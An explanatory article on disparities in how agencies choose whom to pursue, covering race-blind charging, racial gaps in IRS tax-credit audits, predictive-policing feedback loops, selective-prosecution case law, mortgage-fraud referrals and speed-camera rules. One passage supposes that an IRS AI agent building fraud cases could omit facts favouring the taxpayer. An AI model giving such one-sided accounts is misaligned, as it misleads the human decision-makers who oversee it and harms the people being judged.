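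After seeing the full file, prosecutors reversed 144 of 416 preliminary decisions, or 35 per cent. In 95 of those reversals, they dropped a case they had expected to charge. The full file can include photographs and video, so many final decisions depended on material that may have revealed the suspect's race.

A randomised trial should give a better answer. In the trial's registration, *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) planned to assign about 49,000 cases at five sites to race-blind or ordinary review. They calculated about an 81 per cent chance of detecting an effect if Black and Hispanic arrestees were initially charged at a rate 2.75 percentage points higher and blinding removed nine-tenths of that gap. The trial could easily miss a smaller improvement. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that it had recently concluded, but gave no results.

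The trial's main outcome is whether prosecutors file charges, but the strongest evidence of unequal treatment is about which charges they file. Even a clear success in the trial would therefore not show that blinding closes the gap in mandatory minimums.

Blinding could also do harm. The prosecutors in Shaffer's study who compensated for bias could not do so if they didn't know the defendant's race. Walia and colleagues suggest that prosecutors in places where most arrestees belong to a minority may assume that every suspect does, and treat everyone more harshly. Brendon Woods, Alameda County's chief public defender, told Poggio that cases would still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods, no matter what information the software removed.

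Prosecutors using the researchers' software have informally reported that the procedure also adds about 20 per cent to the time they spend on each case. If every case took that much longer, an office with the same staff could handle about a sixth fewer cases.

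## When software ranks the cases, who is put first?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so it doesn't need software to hide race from its staff. Most households send it a return every year, so unlike the police, it doesn't have to decide where to patrol. But it audits only about one return in 190, and a computer program picks many of the returns it audits.

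Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

The researchers estimated each taxpayer's race from their first name, surname and census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. Suppose 12 per cent of people are Black, and a taxpayer's first name, surname and block group are two, three and four times as common among Black people as among others. The odds that this taxpayer is Black are 12/88 × 2 × 3 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77 per cent. The calculation assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race. That isn't quite true, but the main results barely changed when the researchers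 used the block group alone.

One way to use these probabilities is to count the taxpayer in the example as 77 per cent of a Black taxpayer and 23 per cent of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a ratio of 2.9. This method understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits those who really are Black more often.

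Another way is to fit a straight line to the audit rates of people with different estimated probabilities of being Black, and read off the rates at 0 and 100 per cent. This gives the ratio of 4.7. It overstates the gap if names and neighbourhoods typical of Black people are also associated with more audits for some other reason, such as low income.

Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which record self-reported race, and both conditions held in that group. The true ratio therefore probably lies between the two figures.

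### A tax credit for low-paid workers

Most of the disparity comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The EITC is the largest cash welfare programme in the United States. In 2014 it paid up to $6,143 to a taxpayer with three or more children. To claim a child, the taxpayer must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year.

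The IRS audits people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC) more than four times as often as other taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues trace this to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for heavier enforcement. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that accounts for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audits. Around 70 per cent of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants.

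A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited. It compares returns with birth records, custody records and other data, and no employee reviews its selections. The IRS then usually writes to the taxpayer to ask for proof, for example that a child lives with them. In about two-thirds of these audits it withholds the refund until the matter is settled, and a taxpayer who doesn't answer generally loses the credit.

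### Overclaimed credits or unpaid tax?

The IRS has said publicly that it uses the Dependent Database to find people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. This can put different people first than looking for people who underpay their taxes would.

Suppose one claimant wrongly lists two children and receives $5,000 too much in credits. Another hides most of the income from a business, and so appears poor enough for a $3,000 credit and avoids $15,000 in tax. If software ranks the returns by overclaimed credits, the claimant who listed the children comes first, but if it ranks them by total underreported tax, the business owner does, with $18,000.

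Ordinary audit records can't show what a different ranking would find, because nobody knows what errors were in the returns the IRS didn't audit. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns every year, checking almost every line, to measure compliance. Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. They had the EITC claimants in the sample, whose errors were known, stand in for all claimants. They then ranked them in several ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45 per cent, close to the real audit rate for claimants.

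In reality, on the researchers' lower estimate of the gap, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of others. The simulated rankings gave these results:

| Ranking | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
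| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Agencies could not use the two "actual" rankings, because they learn the true amounts only after an audit. These rankings separate the effect of the goal from that of prediction errors. Changing the goal reverses the disparity whether or not the predictions are perfect.

Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different mistakes. Auditors found a wrongly claimed child on about 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns and 16 per cent of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure is part of the reason, since the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child, and Black Americans are less likely to marry. The claimants who hide the most business income are disproportionately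 non-Black. Mistakes about children can't cost the government more than the maximum credit, but losses from hidden income have no such limit, so business owners dominate a ranking by total tax lost.

Differences in overclaiming explain only part of the gap. Black claimants do overclaim more, and a defender of the IRS could argue that it is entitled to look for overclaimed credits. But a perfect ranking by overclaimed credits would produce a difference of about 1.1 percentage points between the groups' audit rates, and the actual difference is almost 2.

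Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. The researchers tested the Dependent Database's measure of whether someone had wrongly claimed a child and found that its errors differed by race. Birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are also much more likely to lack the father's details. A father who lives with his child may therefore look suspicious because the birth certificate lacks his details. This fits the study's finding that the racial gap was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents. The researchers call their evidence on prediction errors suggestive, partly because the details of the IRS's model are confidential.

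### What a better target costs

Business returns take longer to audit. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that an audit costs about $370 for an EITC return with substantial business income and $23 for any other EITC return. Ranking by total underreported tax would raise the share of audits that go to these business returns from 3 to 93 per cent, and so raise the average cost from roughly $33 to $345. Based on the two predicted rankings in the table, the extra $310 or so would uncover about $4,200 more per audit.

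That is a very good return if the IRS can spend ten times as much on these audits. If its budget is fixed, it could afford only a tenth as many, and on these averages each dollar would uncover about $30 instead of $180. The true difference is probably smaller, because a shorter list would contain only the most promising tax returns, and a $23 letter about a child won't uncover everything that a line-by-line audit did. Still, the figures help explain why an understaffed agency would choose the cheap audits.

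The IRS could also change only the ranking and keep the current share of audits that go to business returns. Elzayn and colleagues found that this would still narrow the racial gap, although Black claimants would make up a larger share of those audited than if the IRS were free to choose more business returns. This reform would need far less money than auditing more business returns, so cost alone is a poor reason to leave the ranking unchanged.

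### How the IRS responded

The head of the IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. The next year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the IRS selects these returns. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that the agency's regular reviews of the Dependent Database didn't fully consider whether its data and assumptions could cause bias. Some of the database's risk scores varied by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but all were still open in January 2025.

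The IRS division that handles most EITC audits had meanwhile cut the number it started by 53 per cent, from 183,607 in fiscal 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The division more than doubled its other audits over the same period, from 64,526 to 160,107.

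Halving the number of EITC audits spares many Black claimants a frozen refund, but if the ranking stays the same, they will still be about three times as likely as other claimants to be audited.

The IRS has also worked on the ranking itself, and in 2024 it introduced a new scoring model and planned to test two more. One uses machine learning to find people who aren't eligible for the credits they claim. It might make fewer errors than the Dependent Database, but it is built for the same purpose, and even a perfect ranking by overclaimed credits selects more Black claimants. The other looks for false business expenses on the returns of people who claim the EITC or similar credits, which is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues proposed. The IRS began testing it in August 2024, using audits by letter to keep costs down.

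In May 2025, TIGTA reported that the IRS had no results yet and had set no goals for reducing the disparity. Officials told the inspectors that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographic characteristics. But an official still has to choose whether "noncompliance" means overclaimed credits or unpaid tax, and the parent and the business owner in the earlier example swap places in the ranking depending on that choice.

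The IRS has since lost many of the people it would need for harder audits. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the number of employees in examination and collection fell from 27,217 to 19,612 during fiscal 2025. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 to 58,000 in fiscal 2024, then fell. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports that audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more dropped by another two-thirds in fiscal 2026, to 2,264. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 than the year before (CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*).

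The agency expects to make up for some of this by using AI to choose the remaining audits more carefully. It had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, 43 of them for tax compliance and fraud, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But one official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model for prioritising returns, because it might have nobody to carry out the audits.

### When old results shape new rankings

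In 2025 TIGTA recommended that the IRS use its audit results to keep refining its AI models. This is sensible as long as the results measure what people did wrong, but some of them don't. GAO found that when a taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letters, the agency records the audit as one that led to a change, just as if it had found an error. The IRS's own research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. The division responsible for these audits uses past results to plan new ones.

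Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and 40 in each group have made an error. Of the 60 in each group who made no error, 10 in A and 30 in B don't reply, perhaps because they have moved. Because non-replies count as successful audits, the IRS will record 50 successes in A and 70 in B. If it then shifts audits towards returns like those from B, it will get more non-replies, and its records will seem to confirm that the shift was right. GAO recommended also calculating the success rate without non-replies.

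Predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur, can create a similar loop. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but by chance police have recorded 10 offences in A and 11 in B. Each day, the software sends the only patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded offences, and the patrol records one offence wherever it goes. After 100 days, police have recorded 10 offences in A and 111 in B. Every recorded offence is real, and nobody has treated a resident of B more harshly than a resident of A in the same situation.

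Reports from the public weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where the patrol goes. If residents of each neighbourhood also report one offence a day, the totals after 100 days are 110 and 211. The ratio is then about 2 instead of 11, which is still wrong. Splitting the patrols in proportion to recorded crime would prevent the runaway growth, but it wouldn't correct the original error. If B started with 60 per cent of recorded offences, it would get 60 per cent of the patrols, and about 60 per cent of the offences that patrols record would still come from B.

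In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed records of drug crime in Oakland, California, into the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing program. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they found that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys suggest that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. The study was a simulation, and no officers acted on the algorithm's predictions.

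In Los Angeles, officers did act on the software's predictions. In a randomised trial in three police divisions, patrols went to places chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human crime analysts on others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two in the racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent per 1,000 minutes of patrol time, compared with patrols that followed the analysts (CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website).

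The trial is better evidence of what happens on the street than a simulation, although PredPol's founders took part in the research. But it compares the algorithm with analysts who may have relied on similar records, so it can't show that either sent patrols to the right places. The trial also measured different crimes, namely burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims often report. Police find most drug offences themselves, so drug records depend much more on where officers already go. A department could reasonably use such software for burglary but not for drugs.

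### When staff overrule the score

The Dependent Database makes its selections without human review. GAO reports that most of the IRS's AI tools for compliance and fraud instead give a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides whether to go ahead.

An official who knows something that the software doesn't can reduce a disparity. Suppose a program selects 40 tax returns from group A and 60 from group B for audit, including 20 from B only because a birth certificate omits the father. A reviewer who asks for school records can clear those 20 returns, leaving 40 from each group. But a reviewer who is quicker to believe people in A might clear 20 of their returns instead, and then B would have three times as many audits as A.

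In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect, and hotline staff decide which calls to send to investigators. Staff who overrode the scores narrowed the gap between Black and white children, which is a reason not to make staff follow a score automatically. But overrides may not do much to narrow the gap in foster care, because hotline decisions explained only a small part of the foster-care gap that Baron and colleagues found.

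Reviewers can also only correct the cases that reach them. If software ranks EITC claimants by overclaimed credits, reviewers will rarely see the business owners who hide large incomes.

The IRS may soon automate more of the work between flagging a return and deciding the case. In November 2026, an IRS official said the agency was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026). Existing models would still flag unusual returns, the AI agent would assemble a case, and a person would decide. That person will find it harder to overrule the software if the AI agent leaves out facts in the taxpayer's favour.

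## Can a person prove they were singled out?

Under the US Constitution, officials may not pick someone to prosecute because of race, even if that person is guilty. Choosing offenders on a forbidden ground is selective enforcement, which courts call selective prosecution when a prosecutor makes the choice. To win, a defendant needs clear evidence of both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. For effect, the defendant must show that officials did not pursue people of another race in a similar position. For purpose, the defendant must show that officials acted because of race, not just that they knew a policy would fall mostly on one group.

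### Twenty-four Black defendants out of 24

The main obstacle comes earlier, when the defendant asks to see the government's files, and it dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had charged a group of Black men with selling crack cocaine. The federal public defender's office showed that the defendants were Black in all 24 crack cases it had closed in 1991. The trial judge ordered the government to list three years of similar cases, give the defendants' races and explain how it chose whom to charge. The government refused, the judge dismissed the case, and the Supreme Court ruled for the government, 8 to 1.

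The Court held that defendants must produce some evidence of discriminatory effect and purpose before a judge may order disclosure. To show discriminatory effect, they must point to people of other races who could have faced the same charges but didn't. The list of 24 cases didn't meet this requirement because it contained only people the government had prosecuted.

The Court thought the defendants could have looked for dealers of other races whom California had prosecuted and whom federal officers knew about but hadn't charged. The choice of court mattered a great deal, because one defendant faced a possible life sentence in federal court and might have served as little as six years under state law. But a defence lawyer can find state cases in public records and still not know which of those dealers federal agents had heard of, because that information is in the files the defendant is asking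 to see. One defence lawyer swore that many people who weren't Black faced crack charges in state court, but the Court dismissed this as anecdotal.

The Court also cited figures showing that more than 90 per cent of people sentenced federally for crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. In dissent, Justice Stevens objected that the right comparison was with the people who committed the crime. About 65 per cent of people who had used crack were white, but white people made up only 4 per cent of those convicted of trafficking it in federal court in 1993. The usage figure is an imperfect benchmark, since using crack isn't selling it. But conviction figures are a weaker one, because they reflect the same prosecutors' choices that the defendants were challenging.

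In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to a Black defendant who wanted to know how the government chose death-penalty cases. Without a full hearing, it reversed an order requiring the government to disclose that information. *United States v. Askia Washington*, from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, describes defendants' experience with the rule as "less a challenge and more a rout". The government conceded in that case that neither the Supreme Court nor the Third Circuit had ever found enough evidence to allow inspection of prosecutors' decision-making.

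### A list of everyone left alone

*Armstrong* cites one successful claim, from 1886. San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused 200 Chinese applicants and approved 80 others under similar conditions. The launderers could prove the unequal treatment because everyone had to apply, so there was a record of the people the city approved. A log of every flag, including those nobody pursues, would be a similar record.

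A log could give defendants more evidence, as in the case of the hypothetical agency that pursued only flagged people with a police record. A defendant from group B could use the log to show that the agency left 6,950 people in group A alone and pursued people in B at four times the rate for A. The agency pursued 250 people from B, whereas a lottery would have selected more than 125 people from B well under 1 per cent of the time.

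Pointing to similar people who weren't pursued would soon prove little, though. Even after a fair lottery, the log would contain 6,800 people from A and 1,700 from B whom the agency never pursued, so any defendant could find a similar person among them. *Armstrong*'s requirement to identify such people is a barrier because they are usually hard to find. With complete logs, judges would have to compare selection rates and decide how large a gap needs an explanation.

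The two sides would also disagree about who is similar. The agency would say that only people with a police record are comparable, which would make the gap disappear. The defendant would reply that unequal policing produced the records. Judges routinely treat criminal history as relevant, so the agency would probably win this argument unless the defendant had good evidence about the earlier policing. Many logs also won't record race, and estimating it from names and addresses works better for millions of tax returns than for a few hundred cases.

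### Getting hold of the log

A defendant may have to meet *Armstrong*'s test before getting the log, even though the log may contain the evidence needed to meet it. The police may not have the log, and a vendor or platform that does can object that it contains trade secrets or other people's private messages. The defendant's claim is also weaker if a company decides whom to report, as OpenAI does with violent conversations, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection generally binds only the government.

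The agency may also have deleted the flags it didn't pursue, understandably, because someone whom software wrongly flagged as a child abuser would want that record gone. An agency could instead remove the names and keep the score, the reason for the flag and what staff did with it. If it also kept each person's group, it could calculate selection rates, but the records might not show whether two cases were alike.

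Even a perfect log doesn't show why an agency singled someone out. The Supreme Court's test comes from *Wayte v. United States* (1985), which concerned young men who hadn't registered for the military draft. The government prosecuted only a few of them, chosen from those who had announced their refusal or been reported by others. Most were vocal opponents of the draft, but the Court found no proof that the government had chosen them because they protested. An agency that acts on whatever tips it receives could make the same defense.

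Evidence of discriminatory purpose is more likely to be in the emails and design documents of the people who set the software's rules. If they considered two rules that worked equally well and chose the one that burdened B more, they would need to explain why. In *Armstrong*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a defendant must still find similar people who escaped prosecution if prosecutors directly admit a discriminatory purpose.

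### Why police get less protection than prosecutors

Three federal appeals courts have made disclosure easier for defendants who complain about the police. All three cases involved fake stash-house robberies.

In *United States v. Paul Davis, Jr* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit refused to give defendants access to prosecutors' files in Chicago, where about four-fifths of the defendants in these stings were Black. The court reasoned that if 24 Black defendants out of 24 hadn't been enough in *Armstrong*, four-fifths couldn't be. But the defendants mainly objected to how agents had chosen the targets. Courts presume that prosecutors act constitutionally, and the law keeps much of their deliberation confidential. Agents lack these protections, since they regularly testify and defence lawyers may attack their honesty. The court added that racial bias by agents would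 be unconstitutional even if prosecutors then chose cases by a race-blind lottery.

The Seventh Circuit still rejected the trial judge's order, which could have covered millions of documents. It told judges to begin with a limited inquiry, such as sworn statements from the agents on the case. If that gives reason to suspect discrimination, the judge can read the agency's targeting criteria in private. The court accepted that agencies have good reason to keep these criteria secret, and compared them to the IRS's audit criteria, which would help people avoid detection if they became public. A judge could examine a flagging program's settings in the same way, though most judges would need an expert to explain them.

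The Third Circuit followed in *Washington* in 2017. It requires defendants to offer reliable statistics, or equally good evidence, that support a reasonable inference of discrimination. At this early stage, they need not identify similar people whom the police ignored. The court also noted that the stings followed official manuals and targeting criteria, and that policies are easier to challenge than one officer's judgement. A program that ranks leads seems closer to a policy than to one officer's judgement. The easier rule also covers prosecutors when they act as investigators, which might include running their own flagging software.

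In *United States v. Daryle Sellers* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit required only "something more than mere speculation". The defence had shown that at least 39 of 51 people charged after such stings in the Los Angeles area were Black or Hispanic; the race of the other 12 was unknown. The majority reasoned that nobody could list the people informants might have approached, because "there is simply no statistical record". Judge Graber dissented, finding the defence's evidence too weak under any standard.

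A complete log would weaken part of that reasoning. The government could argue that the comparison group now exists, so the stricter rule should apply again. A sensible court would first ask who holds the log, because applying the stricter rule would be unfair to a defendant who isn't allowed to see it.

The easier rule may not apply far beyond stings. The Third Circuit noted that the Fourth and Tenth Circuits had applied *Armstrong*'s test to police too. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit observed that *Sellers* could be read as covering only such stings. Trial judges have sometimes gone further. In 2016 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered partial disclosure to defendants who said that both police and prosecutors had selected them by race.

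None of these rulings changed what a defendant must eventually prove. The Chicago defendants obtained enough data for a full statistical study, but Judge Castillo still ruled against them.

### California drops the need to prove intent

California's Racial Justice Act, in force since 2021, gives state defendants another route. They can win by showing that the county's prosecutors sought or obtained convictions for more serious offences more often against people of their race than against similar people of other races who had done similar things. They need only show that this is more likely than not, and they don't have to prove intent. Statistics count as evidence, and prosecutors can respond with race-neutral reasons for the difference.

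Under the Act, the people being compared also don't have to be identical, and if criminal history is relevant, the judge must consider evidence that biased policing may have affected it. Data is easier to get too. In *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), a state appeals court held that a defendant requesting it needs only a plausible factual basis for suspecting a violation, which is far less than *Armstrong* requires.

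In 2023 a judge in Contra Costa County found that prosecutors had pursued charges carrying life without parole more often against Black defendants in gang-related murder cases. The judge struck those allegations from a case against four men, who still faced murder charges. They would have been very unlikely to win that ruling in federal court without evidence that prosecutors intended to discriminate. One ruling can't show how often such claims succeed, and prosecutors can fairly object that charging data may omit real differences between murders.

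The Act would be less useful to someone relying on a log of flags. Its statistical provisions compare defendants' charges, convictions and sentences, so they don't clearly cover people whom police flagged but never arrested.

### Two homes, both a primary residence

Political selection is as hard to prove as racial selection. A dispute over mortgage fraud in 2025 and 2026 illustrates this for an offence that can be detected from records. Lenders usually charge less for a loan on the borrower's main home than on a second home or a rental property. Someone who takes out two loans close together, each for a "primary residence", may have lied to a lender, or may have changed their plans or overlooked a mistake on a form. Fraud requires a knowing falsehood, so the two loan records can prompt an investigation but can't prove fraud by themselves.

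William Pulte, whom President Trump appointed to run the Federal Housing Finance Agency, sent several such leads to the Justice Department in 2025. They concerned Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, New York attorney general Letitia James, who had sued Trump for fraud, and two Democrats in Congress, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell. All four deny wrongdoing.

Cook is accused of describing both a house in Michigan and a flat in Atlanta as her primary residence, and of advertising the flat for rent about 14 months after signing its mortgage. The White House adds that she never disclosed any rental income. In *Response by Governor Lisa D. Cook to August 5, 2026, Notice*, her lawyer, Lowell (2026), denies any intentional wrongdoing and cites a mortgage expert who found no proof that she benefited. In *Just days before the Fed meeting, Trump continues push*, Suderman (2025) reported new evidence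 in her favour, a loan estimate that described the Atlanta flat as a vacation home.

Similar records aren't rare. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia matched mortgages to credit records and found that borrowers across the market misstated whether they would live in the property, both during and after the housing bubble. ProPublica reported in September 2025 that three members of Trump's cabinet also had more than one primary-residence mortgage, which can be lawful.

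Officials say they followed the facts. The Justice Department argued that removing Cook for misconduct would "strengthen, not diminish" the Federal Reserve's integrity, according to CBS News. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, spoke of holding James accountable for "unlawful conduct" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). There is a reasonable case for checking senior officials more closely than other borrowers, especially those who oversee banks or enforce the law. A person accused of fraud also cannot use the fact that others got away with it as a defence.

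Cook's lawyer told the Arizona Daily Star that the allegations "are not about real estate paperwork" and are an attempt to make the Federal Reserve do what Trump wants. The critics' best evidence is that three of the four people named above are Democrats and the fourth, Cook, was appointed by a Democratic president. But Raw Story's *Trump's intel pick targeted Todd Blanche with mortgage-fraud microscope* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Pulte also examined the mortgages of Todd Blanche, the attorney general and Trump's former personal lawyer. If so, the searches weren't confined to opponents, though examining someone's records is a different decision from referring them for prosecution.

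It matters a lot whether staff searched all the loans for suspicious pairs or began with a list of names. Searching all the loans produces a list of everyone with similar records, so an auditor could compare the people referred with those left alone. Starting with names is like following one driver until they break a traffic rule, and it leaves no list of other offenders. An auditor could tell which search took place from a log of whose records staff opened and when.

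### What the courts have decided

The courts have so far ruled mostly on procedure. Trump tried to dismiss Cook in August 2025, ten days after the referral, under a law that lets a president remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office during the case because she hadn't received notice and a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) stresses that the Court did not address the facts of the mortgages. Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that "apparent mortgage fraud" was sufficient cause (The Daily Signal's *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case*).

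The ruling does let judges consider motive. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the key issue is whether the stated cause really implies unfitness or is an effort to get "a more congenial replacement". Courts should defer to the president on this but needn't be naive. Cook gets this inquiry into motive because a law protects her office. An ordinary borrower doesn't get one, and neither does a driver in a pretextual stop under the Fourth Amendment, as *Whren* established. The White House began a second attempt to remove Cook that August, this time with written notice, as Tucker and Wiseman (2026) reported in *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*.

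In October 2025 a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone, indicted James for bank fraud and making false statements to a lender. In *United States of America v. Letitia A. James* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia dismissed the case because Lindsey Halligan, the only prosecutor who had presented it to the grand jury, held her post unlawfully. Halligan, a former White House aide, was appointed two weeks before the indictment and had never prosecuted a case before then.

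James had also argued that Trump's animosity drove the prosecution, according to the ABA Journal, but the judge dismissed the case without ruling on that claim. Prosecutors then failed twice to persuade other grand juries to charge her (Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Appeals Dismissal of James, Comey Indictments*). Those refusals suggest the evidence was weak, though they don't prove why the government chose her. The Justice Department appealed the dismissal, and the appeals court scheduled a hearing for September 15, 2026 (Washington Examiner's *Appeals court sets September hearing*).

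An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can investigate how staff chose their targets without waiting for a defendant to meet *Armstrong*'s test. In October 2026, Kurtz (2026) reported in *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* that Pulte planned to cut the budget of his agency's inspector general by more than 60 per cent. Kurtz sees this as retaliation for an earlier investigation of Pulte. The inspector general's staff told Congress that the cut would end essentially all of their criminal investigations, which include mortgage fraud cases.

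## Which rules for choosing among leads reduce disparity?

Someone who suspects unfair selection usually has to prove it afterwards, using files the government holds. An agency can prevent some of the unfairness by deciding in advance how it will choose leads. For example, it can hide race from prosecutors or change what an audit model looks for. It can also leave part of the choice to chance or put it in writing.

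### A lottery within bands of severity

An agency can pursue every serious case and draw the rest at random, so that nobody can favour a friend or a neighbourhood in the draw. If staff at the hypothetical agency with 9,000 flags and capacity for 500 cases class 200 flags as serious, they pursue all 200 and draw 300 more from the other 8,800, each of which has a 3.4 per cent chance of being chosen.

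But disparity can still enter through the definition of "serious". The flags cover 7,200 people in group A and 1,800 in group B, or 90 per cent of each group's offenders. If staff define seriousness by harm to the victim, and equal shares of each group's flags meet the definition, 160 serious cases come from A and 40 from B, and the two groups run the same risk. If staff instead count a case as serious when the person has several earlier arrests, and half of the serious cases come from B, flagged people in B run four times the risk of those in A.

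| Serious cases | Pursued from A | Pursued from B | Risk for A's offenders | Risk for B's offenders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 from A, 40 from B | 400 | 100 | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 100 from A, 100 from B | 342 | 158 | 4.3% | 7.9% | 1.8 |
| 200 from A, 200 from B | 281 | 219 | 3.5% | 10.9% | 3.1 |

In the last row, the definition is loose enough to cover 400 cases, leaving only 100 to the lottery. If B's offenders did more harm, that could justify a higher risk for B. But the agency would have to show that the band measures harm and not past policing.

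A lottery also helps with the selective labels problem. If investigators confirm 240 of the 300 flags they draw, about 80 per cent of the flags they didn't draw are probably correct, give or take five percentage points. The IRS's random audits show that a large agency can run such a lottery.

Choosing leads by lottery instead of by strength misses more wrongdoing the more the leads differ. In New York, the most promising 6 per cent of stops for suspected weapons found half the weapons, whereas a random 6 per cent would have found about 6 per cent of them. A lottery therefore makes most sense for leads that seem equally strong to investigators, such as two reports of a single old image.

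### Published thresholds

*Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) let six California cities try speed cameras and set the threshold for a ticket at 11 miles an hour over the limit. The cities must put up signs and list the camera locations online. Legislators can announce such a threshold without the risk that prosecutors in Texas and Georgia face.

A fixed threshold prevents discounts like those that Florida officers gave. But drivers learn that they can go 10 miles an hour over the limit without a fine, and people could learn from a published fraud threshold how much they could steal without being pursued. An agency could reduce this problem by also pursuing a small random sample of cases below the threshold.

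The software's threshold may differ from the published one. Oakland's speed-camera system screened out valid violations until an update in early February 2026, according to the City of Oakland's *Oakland Speed Safety Cameras* (2026). Warnings then rose to more than 7,000 a day.

California also limits speed cameras to dangerous streets, streets known for racing and school zones, and requires the sites to be geographically and socioeconomically diverse. If most potential sites are in low-income neighbourhoods, the city must explain why those places have so many speed-related deaths and injuries. Oakland's staff listed 36 places and chose the 18 with the most speeding, according to *An Early Analysis of Speed Safety Camera Program Rollout in California* (Blodgett, 2025). Choosing sites this way makes it hard to target a neighbourhood for its residents' race, but it doesn't guarantee equal numbers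 of tickets.

### Warnings before penalties

Each programme issues only warnings for its first 60 days. After that, a vehicle caught going 11 to 15 miles an hour over the limit still gets only a warning if it is the vehicle's first violation in that city. These rules apply equally to every driver, whereas a patrol officer might warn a polite driver and fine a rude one.

*Speed Safety Camera Program One Year Review* (Leng and Hornbostel, 2026) reported that about 65 per cent of the owners who received a warning or citation in San Francisco did not receive a second, though some may not have passed a camera again. In Oakland, 58 per cent of citations went to addresses outside the city.

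Roadside counts are better evidence, because they include drivers who never received a notice. Oakland measured traffic in 2024, before it announced the camera sites, and again in 2025, before it installed the cameras. Speeding fell at several sites between the two counts. The city reports a 23 per cent drop in average speeds, but this probably refers to the number of speeding cars. The speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay at or below fell by only 3 miles an hour over two years.

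Warnings also make the citation figures harder to interpret. Leng and Hornbostel, who presented San Francisco's results, point out that the share of citations issued for driving at least 16 miles an hour over the limit fell from more than half to less than 30 per cent. But slower speeders could receive a citation only after using up their warning, so their share of citations would have grown even if nobody had slowed down.

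Waiving the fine for a first offence doesn't necessarily narrow a disparity. Suppose a camera catches a driver from one neighbourhood once a year and a driver from another twice, because the second driver passes it more often. If each violation brings a $50 fine, they pay $50 and $100. If the first violation brings only a warning, they pay nothing and $50. Both drivers save $50, so the gap between them is still $50.

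### Fines scaled to income

California's camera fines depend on speed and, for poorer people, on income. *Vehicle Code section 22429* requires cities to cut fines by 80 per cent for indigent people, including those who receive certain public benefits, and by 50 per cent for others with incomes up to 250 per cent of the federal poverty level. For someone living alone, that limit was $39,125 in 2025.

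| Speed | Standard fine | Low income | Indigent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 mph over the limit | $50 | $25 | $10 |
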